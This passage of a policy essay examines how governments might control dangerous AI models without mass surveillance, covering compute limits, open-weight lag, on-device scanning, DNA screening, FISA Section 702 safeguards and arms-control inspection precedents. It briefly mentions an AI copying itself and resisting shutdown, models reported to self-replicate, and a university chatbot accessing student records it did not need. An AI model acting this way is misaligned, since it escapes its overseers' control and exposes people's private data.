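Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because its developer could not prove that no copy survived. Ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves more copies along the way. A developer could also secretly keep a copy much more easily than an outsider could steal one. Barnett concludes that governments would have to monitor the developer from then on, and that even this might come too late. If the weights became public, the release would be almost impossible to reverse.

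Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build another model that would, or be modified to do either. This broad definition would include a model that was harmless in itself but very good at AI research, and companies are racing to build one.

Whether a small cluster can run a given model depends largely on memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 16 of them, the most that could go undeclared under the MIRI draft, hold 1.28 terabytes. That is enough for a one-terabyte model but not for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), and at half a byte each they take up 1.4 terabytes. But 16 H200s, which calculate at the same speed as H100s and have 141 gigabytes each, would hold it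 easily. A limit on computing speed alone therefore does not determine which models people can run.

### How long training limits would last

Limits on training could also stop working, for example because of *distributed training*, in which many small clusters train a single model over the internet. A cluster of sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so eight such clusters would need about three months if they lost no time exchanging data. The MIRI draft treats chips that work together as a single cluster, so this would be illegal, but someone would have to detect it. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the limit on cluster size, having internet providers look for suspicious data transfers, or giving the job of detection to intelligence agencies. The last two would mean examining traffic on private connections.

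The other way is that training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a constant factor every year, then

years needed = log(total reduction) ÷ log(yearly reduction).

A 10,000-fold reduction in the computation needed would let one chip do the work of 10,000 in the same time. Barnett cites estimates of a 3-fold to 60-fold reduction each year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2-fold to 6-fold.

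| Yearly reduction in compute needed | From 10,000 chips to 16 | From 10,000 chips to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 9.3 years | 13.3 years |
| 3-fold | 5.9 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | 3.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 60-fold | 1.6 years | 2.2 years |

Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the same money buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year as the year before. Combined with a 3-fold annual gain in efficiency, this makes training 3.9 times cheaper each year, so the cost would fall 10,000-fold in 6.8 years, instead of the 8.4 years it would take with efficiency gains alone.

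The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The 3-fold figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the compute language models needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months. Higher estimates tend to measure how little compute a later model needs to match an earlier one's abilities. That includes gains from better data and from training on a stronger model's answers, which the first developer to reach those abilities could not have used. The higher estimates may be more relevant here, since a small group would usually be copying what a large company had already done.

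There is also little data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that, for the same training compute, models gained between 0.1 and 1.6 points a year on its capability scale. It warns that carelessly applying the method could give a yearly improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, if a fivefold difference between two models released a month apart is assumed to repeat every month.

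Efficiency gains may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. If this is right, a group with 16 chips would benefit less than the average figures imply. A cap on large training runs might also slow the efficiency gains that could make the cap useless. But AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which could make efficiency improve faster.

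Nobody can tell from these figures what year training limits would fail, but even a threshold that works well today would probably need to be lowered within a few years.

### How far open-weight models trail

A dangerous model could reach small machines much sooner if a large company trained it and published the weights. No one would then have to train anything at home, so the relevant delay is how long the best open-weight models take to catch up with the best commercial ones.

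That delay was about three months at the start of December. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on one index. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a commercial model had reached 64 days before Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so by the start of December it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

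Other measures give longer delays. The research group Epoch AI finds an average delay of four months since January 2026 on its general index. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, compares GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that measure, with earlier commercial models. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares 17 benchmarks, found gaps of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to tests they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to real ability. All these figures use the release dates of commercial models, but companies may have had equally good models internally for some time before release.

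Some models that anyone can download are too large to run at home. Kimi K3 would need a cluster costing hundreds of thousands of dollars, or rented chips whose owner could check who the customer was. But Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that one gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real delay may be somewhat longer, because Epoch AI says small models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests. Its data end in August 2025. If the estimate still roughly holds, a dangerous ability could spread from a company's servers to home computers in about a year. The efficiency table puts the delay for training on one chip at two years or more.

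### Scanning people's own devices

A government that wanted to stop people from running a dangerous model would have to know what was on their machines. It could require every powerful computer to have a licence or to run software that reports forbidden files. The closest real example is *client-side scanning*, in which a phone or computer checks its owner's content before encrypting and sending it.

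In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud for known child-abuse images. The phone would turn each photo into a fingerprint designed to survive resizing, then compare it with an encrypted list. Apple would learn nothing about an account until the account had about 30 matches. Staff would then look at the matching photos and report real cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year. To stop a government from adding other pictures to the list, Apple would use only fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions.

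The plan failed despite these unusually strong protections. Within two weeks, programmers had extracted the matching software from Apple's operating system and produced different images with the same fingerprint. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. It later said that searching for one kind of content would open the way to bulk surveillance.

The best-known critique of on-device scanning is *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and twelve other security researchers. They argued that it is worse in one respect than scanning on a company's servers, because the software could examine things the owner never sent to anyone. Users cannot check a secret list of targets, so they would have to trust whoever controls it. Criminals could study the scanner on their own devices to learn how to avoid it. *Encryption in the EU Chat Control talks*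 (2026), from the community news site anoni.net, summarises the critique as the view that such scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device.

The objections would apply even more strongly to AI. Anyone could evade software that searches for the exact fingerprints of a forbidden model's files by training the model a little more or storing its numbers less precisely. To detect dangerous use instead, the software would have to read what people type, and there is no list of known dangerous questions to compare it with. The owner of a desktop computer can also replace the operating system, whereas Apple controls the software on iPhones. A plotter could therefore remove the scanner, which would still monitor millions of people who left it on.

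The European Union has been arguing about a related law since 2022. The Commission's original proposal covered encrypted messages, which a provider can scan only on the user's device. In November 2025 the member states' governments dropped the explicit obligation to scan all private messages, according to a report quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). Critics said the new text would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily". A temporary regulation adopted in July 2026 allows voluntary scanning until 3 April 2028 but excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read.

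Governments and the European Parliament disagree about what should replace it. At least nine countries want providers to be able to search for known images, new images and adults approaching children for sex. Parliament wants searches only for known material, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. In late November, negotiators provisionally left encrypted messages out of the permanent law. But on 2 December, Reuter reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026) that a leaked proposal from the Irish presidency would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German bar association warned that this change could allow scanning on devices. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer's *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*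 (2026).

BRF's *Kampf gegen sexuellen Kindesmissbrauch* reports that the seventh round of talks ended on 8 December without agreement. *Chat Control 2.0 Talks End Without Deal* (Breyer, 2026) adds that governments rejected Parliament's offer to leave the temporary rules in place until 2028 and pass the uncontroversial parts of the law. Breyer campaigns against the scanning, so the governments would probably describe this differently.

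After more than four years, Europe still has not made on-device scanning compulsory, even to fight a crime that almost everyone wants stopped. This is some evidence that democracies can resist such measures, but weaker evidence that they would do so after an AI-assisted attack had killed a million people.

### Early limits as a protection for privacy

If a dangerous model on small machines would lead to surveillance of homes and personal devices, preventing or delaying that model protects privacy as well as lives. Inspecting a few companies and limiting their training now might spare the public much more intrusive monitoring later. This is the main consequence of Barnett's argument for ordinary people, although Barnett writes about what governments can control rather than about privacy. It gives people who care about privacy a reason to support early regulation of AI, contrary to the usual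 assumption that they should oppose it.

The argument depends on governments responding with surveillance, which they might not do if they thought it hopeless. But frightened governments sometimes adopt measures that do little good, as the NSA's collection of telephone records showed, so people could lose their privacy without becoming any safer.

One objection is that the dangerous model may never come. Capable open-weight models have been available all year, yet the rise in cyberattacks that the NCSC reported this autumn involved no new weaknesses. Barnett does not claim to know when the danger will arrive, and mostly recommends preparations: locating AI chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, requiring developers to report dangerous abilities, and starting talks between the United States and China. If the danger never came, most of these preparations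 would have wasted some money and little else. The objection is much stronger against a ban on training, which would immediately give up real benefits.

One of the preparations would reduce privacy. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing from cloud companies instead. This would keep the chips in places that are easy to inspect, but a researcher who now works on her own machine would have to use someone else's, and its owner may be able to see what she does.

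Limits on open-weight models would have greater downsides. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases with a model that runs offline on a phone. Models like these are far too small to worry anyone, and a sensible rule would exempt them. More capable open models are a harder case, partly because running a model at home is the most private way to use AI. No company screens the conversation or keeps a record, and no court can order a provider to hand it over. A ban on open models would push their users towards services that do screen conversations, so it would take away some privacy now to protect more later.

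A rough calculation shows how much harm early limits could do and still be worthwhile. Suppose that without them there is a 10 per cent chance that governments will end up monitoring everyone's devices, and that this would reduce each person's wellbeing by 1 per cent every year, as in the earlier break-even calculation. The expected loss is 0.1 per cent, or about nine hours' worth of wellbeing per person a year. Limits that removed the danger entirely would be worth having for privacy alone if they took less than that from the average person. If they only halved the chance, they would have to take less than about four and a half hours a year. A register of data-centre chips would easily meet that standard. A ban that delayed important medical research by several years might not, and its supporters would then have to justify it by the catastrophe it could prevent.

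The most worrying objection is that "accept this now or face something worse later" can justify almost any control. A government could use it to defend banning powerful home computers, or watching AI students before they learn enough to be dangerous. Barnett makes the problem harder by arguing that governments should act early because nobody will recognise the point of no return until after passing it. That may well be true, but it also means no evidence could show that it was too soon to act.

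The earlier test for unacceptable intrusion gives some protection against this. An early control should intrude much less than the surveillance it is supposed to prevent, which rules out watching students. It should also be reversible, and its supporters should be able to say which development would make it unnecessary. A limit on training runs could meet these conditions if a review had to consider, for example, whether models above the limit had turned out to be safe. A permanent ban on research would be less likely to meet them, because it could outlaw the research that might show the danger was exaggerated.

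### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Developers can try to make open-weight models less dangerous before they publish them. One way is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

Hacking is probably a difficult case, because a model that understands software well can work out how to break it. Making biological weapons depends more on specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models of 6.9 billion parameters. These models knew much less about the subject than models trained on unfiltered data, but were otherwise about as capable. They also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material.

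This evidence is encouraging but limited. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest of these attempts took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about 13 minutes. A group using them for a week could do far more training, though it might run out of relevant text first. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, so a user could get round some of the protection by giving the model the right papers or letting it search the web.

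Removing knowledge of weapons from a model requires no surveillance of users and works even on unmonitored computers. But it depends on every developer of a capable open model doing it, and it does nothing about models people have already downloaded. It also would not stop a model from acting against its user's wishes, since that does not require such knowledge.

### Controlling physical inputs

Someone who gets instructions for a pathogen from a model on a home computer still has to make the pathogen. For many pathogens, the easiest way would start with synthetic DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. These companies can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. This shows them what their customers want to make without exposing the conversations of the vast majority of people, who never order DNA.

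This screening has had serious gaps. In 2024 the MIT researchers Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that they had placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and that 36 had sent them. AI can also make screening harder. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues showed in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise their genes. After an update, the software caught on average 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work, but someone could still get one through by submitting many.

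Both problems look easier to solve than monitoring every home computer. DNA suppliers could share information about suspicious orders so that nobody could split an order for a pathogen's DNA among several companies. They could, for instance, use a joint search that reveals only names that appear on more than one list. Machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory are a bigger problem, because their makers would have to build in the screening and the owner might disable it. Someone could also avoid screening by growing a pathogen from a natural sample. Controls on DNA don't prevent cyberattacks, which require only a computer and an internet connection.

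### Making society harder to hurt

The remaining option is to reduce the damage a misused model can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what models can do.

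The case for resilience is clearest in computer security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from 29 October in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. An attacker could do this on rented or private chips, where a chatbot company's screening would not detect it. Shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it would protect everyone who uses the browser, without monitoring the attacker. Defenders can also use the best commercial models to find and repair weaknesses in the months before open-weight models catch up.

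Vaccines, ventilation and protective equipment, unlike surveillance, would also help against natural epidemics, and a tyrant could do little with them.

Kapoor and colleagues rely on change being slow, but it is not equally slow for everyone. A hospital may take years to replace its old software, while an attacker can start using a new model on the day it appears. If a germ spread faster than anyone could make a vaccine, resilience might prevent an existential catastrophe but not the first hundred million deaths.

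It would help even less against a dangerous AI system that could copy itself to new machines and resist being shut down. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered extreme responses such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions. Even these might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

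## Rules and institutions that bind the monitors

Every monitoring system needs someone to decide what it looks for and what happens when it finds something. Cryptography cannot make those decisions, so they depend on laws and institutions, which have a mixed record.

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law behind PRISM, is a useful test of the safeguards people propose for AI monitoring because it has had most of them: a list of permitted topics, a special court, records of searches and an expiry date. The government collects foreigners' messages under this law, and the main dispute is about officials searching them for messages to or from Americans.

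### A closed list of questions

*Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026) lists four topics on which the government may collect information: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and some international drug activity. Goitein works at the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for tighter limits. The drug topic was added recently, and the court approved it even though it acknowledged that agencies would probably collect more of Americans' messages as a result.

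The topics are also too broad to limit the programme's size. It had 89,138 targets in 2013 and 291,824 in 2024. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the community news site anoni.net, cites an official estimate of 349,823 for 2025.

Chemical weapons inspectors work from a much narrower list. When inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) analyse a sample at a factory, they can run their instrument in a "blinded" mode. The software compares the sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and shows only matches, so the factory's recipes stay secret. After the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury, states wanted to add the Novichok nerve agents to the treaty's lists. This required open agreement, which they reached in November 2019.

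A list of what AI monitors may look for would work best if software could test each entry, such as whether a training run exceeded a stated number of FLOP. Officials can fit almost anything into an entry like "threats to national security". Chatbot screening falls between these two examples, because deciding what counts as help with a weapon takes judgement.

### Court authorisation

The court that oversees Section 702 approves the topics and general procedures once a year, but it does not approve individual targets. From 2018 to 2024, the law required the FBI to get a warrant before looking at Americans' messages in certain criminal investigations. According to Goitein, the FBI never complied.

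The court found and criticised many violations. The Brennan Center for Justice recounts, for example, that in October 2018 it ruled that the FBI's procedures broke both the statute and the Constitution, partly because the FBI was not recording its searches properly. But the court often hears only from the government, and it kept renewing the programme. A proposal to require warrants more widely failed in 2024 on a tied vote in the House of Representatives, the Daily Herald reports.

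A court that supervised an AI monitor would need to hear from someone who represented the people searched. It would also need a way to enforce its orders. If the data were encrypted and the court held one of the keys needed to decrypt them, an agency that skipped the warrant would be unable to read them.

### Logs of every search

In 2024 Congress required FBI staff to record a reason for each search for an American's messages and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The FBI's published count of these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026) quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, as saying there had been "zero evidence of intentional abuse" since the reforms.

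The records were incomplete. In August 2024, Justice Department officials learned that the FBI had a "filtering" tool whose searches nobody counted or audited, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026). The department said it had switched the tool off in early 2025. The Brennan Center adds that the FBI, the NSA and the CIA were all using similar tools, according to press reports of a classified court opinion from March 2026. The fall from 119,383 is so large that searches probably did become rarer, but nobody outside the agencies can say by how much.

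Making the log tamper-evident would not have helped, because the FBI did not need to alter any entries. The entries were accurate, but the log left out other searches, just as the data-centre log omits secret work.

Web browsers have a better arrangement for certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. Several companies keep public, tamper-evident logs of these certificates. In September 2015 Google found in these logs that the security company Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Chrome and other browsers now reject most certificates that lack proof of logging. A monitoring system could similarly block each search until it was recorded in independent logs, but this would prevent unlogged searches only if there were no other copy of the data to search.

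### Shared keys

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government decrypt them. Two executive-branch agencies would each hold half of every key, so a president who wanted to abuse the system would have had authority over both halves. The plan collapsed after the researcher Matt Blaze showed in 1994 that users could keep the encryption and disable the government's access.

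Keyholders in a global regime should have different interests, and the number who must agree to each search matters a great deal. Suppose there are five keyholders, and each independently makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time.

| Keys needed | Chance that an improper search goes ahead | Chance that the keyholders block a proper search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41 per cent | 1 in 100,000 |
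| 3 of 5 | 0.9 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 41 per cent |

Requiring three keys works well under these assumptions. But if three of the five keyholders are close allies, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the protection will be much weaker than the table suggests. Keys held only by governments also don't protect someone whom all the governments want to watch. At least one key should therefore belong to a court or privacy regulator whose job is to protect the people searched.

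### Detection without the power to punish

An agency that both searches for offenders and punishes them has a reason to keep searching until it finds something. Section 702 placed extra limits on the FBI's searches because the FBI enforces the law, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) notes.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites but cannot impose sanctions or order an attack. In March 2003 its head told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. He was right, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway. Separating inspection from enforcement probably helped the agency stay honest, but it could not stop governments that had already decided to invade.

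Separation can also fail if the people with the power to punish trust the alert without checking it. In November 2018, Thailand arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer with refugee status in Australia, because Bahrain had obtained an Interpol notice asking police to detain him. The notice broke Interpol's rule protecting refugees. Interpol cancelled it within days, but Thailand held him for more than two months. An AI monitor should send its evidence with any alert, and the police or court that receives it should have to make its own decision.

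### Expiry dates

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. The surveillance continues because existing court orders stay valid for up to a year, and the Brennan Center calculates that collection can go on until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target.

Section 702's expiry had little to do with any judgement about privacy. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats opposed an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. Officials have strong reasons to want the law back. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) cites the government as saying that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. On 18 November, members of Congress were still deciding whether to restore the law through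 the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil-society groups objected that using the bill would avoid a proper debate.

In June, two senior senators had already urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap left by the law's expiry. Expiry dates have still been useful, because Congress passed the 2024 rules on FBI searches when it had to renew the law. For an AI monitoring regime, the expiry date should also apply to the stored data and the equipment. Otherwise a government could let the legal authority lapse while keeping everything it needed to resume monitoring.

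### Remedies for people wrongly flagged

A global monitor would need to correct mistakes about people in countries with very different courts. The nearest precedent is the UN's list of people suspected of links to Al-Qaeda. In October 2001 a Security Council committee put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on it, and governments froze his assets. He had no hearing and could not see the evidence. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2008 that the EU had violated his rights by carrying out the freeze, but the UN did not remove him from the list until 2012.

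Kadi's case and others pushed the Security Council to create an independent ombudsperson in 2009. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless every member of the committee disagrees or one member refers the case to the full Council. This is a fairly strong remedy, but it came late for Kadi, who spent eleven years on the list.

People may also be unable to sue the monitor. The UN has immunity in national courts, and in 2016 an American appeals court cited that immunity when it dismissed a claim by victims of the cholera epidemic that peacekeepers had brought to Haiti. A treaty on AI monitoring should therefore create a complaints tribunal before monitoring starts, with access to secret files and the power to order compensation. A tribunal can later lose its independence, however. Reason magazine describes the US federal privacy watchdog that examined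 the NSA's programmes as "effectively gutted" since January 2025.

### What inspectors have seen

Arms control gives some idea of how much intrusion states will accept. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to ban nuclear tests, but seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors would have had to visit the site to settle doubtful cases.

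The two sides haggled over the number of visits. In August 1960 the United States wanted 20 a year and the Soviet Union offered three, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev accepted inspections again in a letter of 19 December 1962. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union would allow two or three.

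*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that no scientist had produced either number. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could tolerate. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

Science could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose there were 50 suspicious tremors a year and one was a secret nuclear test. Inspecting three at random would find the test 6 per cent of the time, and inspecting seven would find it 14 per cent of the time. Detection would be far from certain in either case, though either number might deter a cautious government from testing.

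The negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban eventually left out underground tests. That removed the need for inspections, and they finished the treaty in 12 days, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for more than 25 years. An AI treaty could leave a similar gap by covering large commercial data centres but not the military ones that most need inspection.

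The 1991 START treaty, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, provided for about a dozen kinds of inspection and described each in detail. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but the host could cover them to hide the design. Americans also lived beside the Russian missile factory at Votkinsk, where they could examine only shipments large enough to hold a missile covered by the treaty. Neither side had to trust the other much, because both had the same rights and knew exactly what the inspectors would see. But access depended on politics. Russia stopped inspections under a successor treaty, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later.

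The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a more flexible rule called *managed access*. If one state accuses another of cheating, inspectors can demand entry to almost any site. The host may cover equipment, put away papers, log off computers or limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random. If it refuses to show something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove by other means that nothing forbidden is there. The convention also lets states respect their constitutional limits on searches, so it does not override a factory owner's rights.

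Managed access is a sensible model for inspecting AI laboratories. An inspector could, for example, count the chips in a room with the screens switched off. But no state is known to have requested one of these accusation-based inspections, so nobody knows whether managed access would work against a determined cheat.

### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to verify that Iraq had destroyed its missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. For three years American intelligence services placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in its teams to spy on the Iraqi military, as Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*, reported. UNSCOM did not know about the operation, according to Gellman's sources. The White House replied that everything it did was to help UNSCOM uncover hidden weapons, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors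 Spy On Iraq?*

Both accounts may be partly true. Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the start, and TIME describes how monitoring gradually turned into spying as they looked for other ways to find the weapons. The spying was function creep by a state taking part in the inspections, and it made Iraq's complaints about spies partly true.

The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that a UN panel recommended using UN employees where possible instead of experts on loan from governments, and monitoring only to carry out Security Council resolutions. An AI inspectorate should adopt both rules, but they would not be enough, because a government can recruit an international employee too. The monitoring equipment also needs checking. Cankaya's fibre splitter, which gives the operator a copy of everything the monitoring device sends out, would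 have made hidden eavesdropping equipment much harder to use.

### Who would govern a global regime

The MIRI draft's council has practical advantages, since its only two members, the United States and China, have the leading developers, and a small council can act quickly when it agrees. Daley imagines a more modest bargain in which the two countries only warn each other of large training runs. Under it, a jointly governed secretariat would compare tamper-evident records with chip inventories and request managed access if something looked wrong.

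Broad membership can make a monitor more representative and harder for a powerful state to block. The OPCW has an executive council of 41 states, with seats for every region. An inspection based on an accusation goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council, or at least 31 members, vote to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, one objection is enough to stop an inspection.

The strongest objection to a council of two is that it would govern people who have no say in it. The United States and China have about 1.75 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, so nearly four in five people live elsewhere. Researchers in other countries could face questioning, and universities there could lose chips, under rules their governments had not approved. Other states do have some leverage. Daley notes that a real regime would need the cooperation of countries that host chips and cloud services, and it would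 also need the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines.

Some of these governments began asking for a role this autumn. On 21 September, leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a Finnish and Norwegian appeal for an international institution that could set standards and "enable verification". It also calls for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. The first signatories included Canada, Germany, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States or China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries at the launch, and others have joined since.

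In Paris on 9 November, governments and companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and share warnings of serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Canada, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere joined.

Bello wants more than pledges and has urged Canada and the European Union to use their Montreal summit to jointly demand access to unreleased models. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, makes a similar case from experience as an AI auditor. August proposes registering advanced models before deployment, a legal deadline for reporting incidents, and independent audits that cover companies' internal testing. In one audit, a university's chatbot had opened students' personal records it did not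 need. The engineers fixed the fault, but nobody had to record it officially.

These demands are easy to defend on privacy grounds, because inspectors of an unreleased model would see the developer's secrets but not the public's conversations. The inspectors would still need to agree on how to test. Bello recounts that researchers at Fudan University found that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found none that had. If a treaty didn't settle on a test before an accusation, each government could choose the one that suited it.

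Giving more governments seats would not necessarily give citizens a voice. Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates signed the September call, and none of them lets voters freely replace its rulers. Alston and Carugati, in *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, argue that how much a state may see of its citizens is a political choice to be made through democratic debate, not by experts or administrators. A global body cannot hold that debate itself. It could publish its list of permitted questions and require national parliaments to approve every addition, though in some countries the approval would mean little.

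### Whether mutual suspicion protects citizens

Rivalry between the United States and China may give ordinary people some protection, since neither is likely to accept a system that lets the other read its citizens' messages. Suspicion between states led to the covers on START warheads and most of the designs for confidential AI verification. Government employees and engineers also use chatbots, so a state that keeps foreign inspectors away from their conversations will often protect everyone else's.

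But suspicion of a foreign government does not limit what a state does to its own people. Alston and Carugati argue that officials always have a reason to see more of what citizens do. They also think that mistakes in favour of surveillance last longer than mistakes in favour of privacy, because later corrections usually don't delete data already collected.

An AI treaty could make excessive monitoring worse. Suppose two rival countries agree that each will screen its own chatbot users for attempts to make biological weapons. Each would check that the other was screening enough, because a missed plotter could harm both countries. Neither would have much reason to complain if the other screened too much or also searched for dissidents.

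Rival states have already agreed to something similar in the UN convention on cybercrime, which Russia proposed and the General Assembly adopted without a vote in December 2024. Neither the United States nor China objected. The convention requires states that join to have powers to collect electronic evidence, and to help one another obtain it for any crime that carries a sentence of at least four years. Human-rights groups warned that in some countries these crimes could include peaceful criticism of the government. The convention's safeguards depend heavily on each country's own law.

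Suspicion between institutions within a country protects citizens better. A court criticised the FBI's searches, and Justice Department officials found the first uncounted tool. Such institutions are weakest in the countries where citizens most need them, and a treaty cannot easily create them there.

A treaty could limit surveillance as well as require it. It could forbid governments from using data collected under it for any other purpose, and let inspectors check that the screening software contained only the agreed questions. A government could still spy on its people with a separate system, but it could not claim that the treaty required this.
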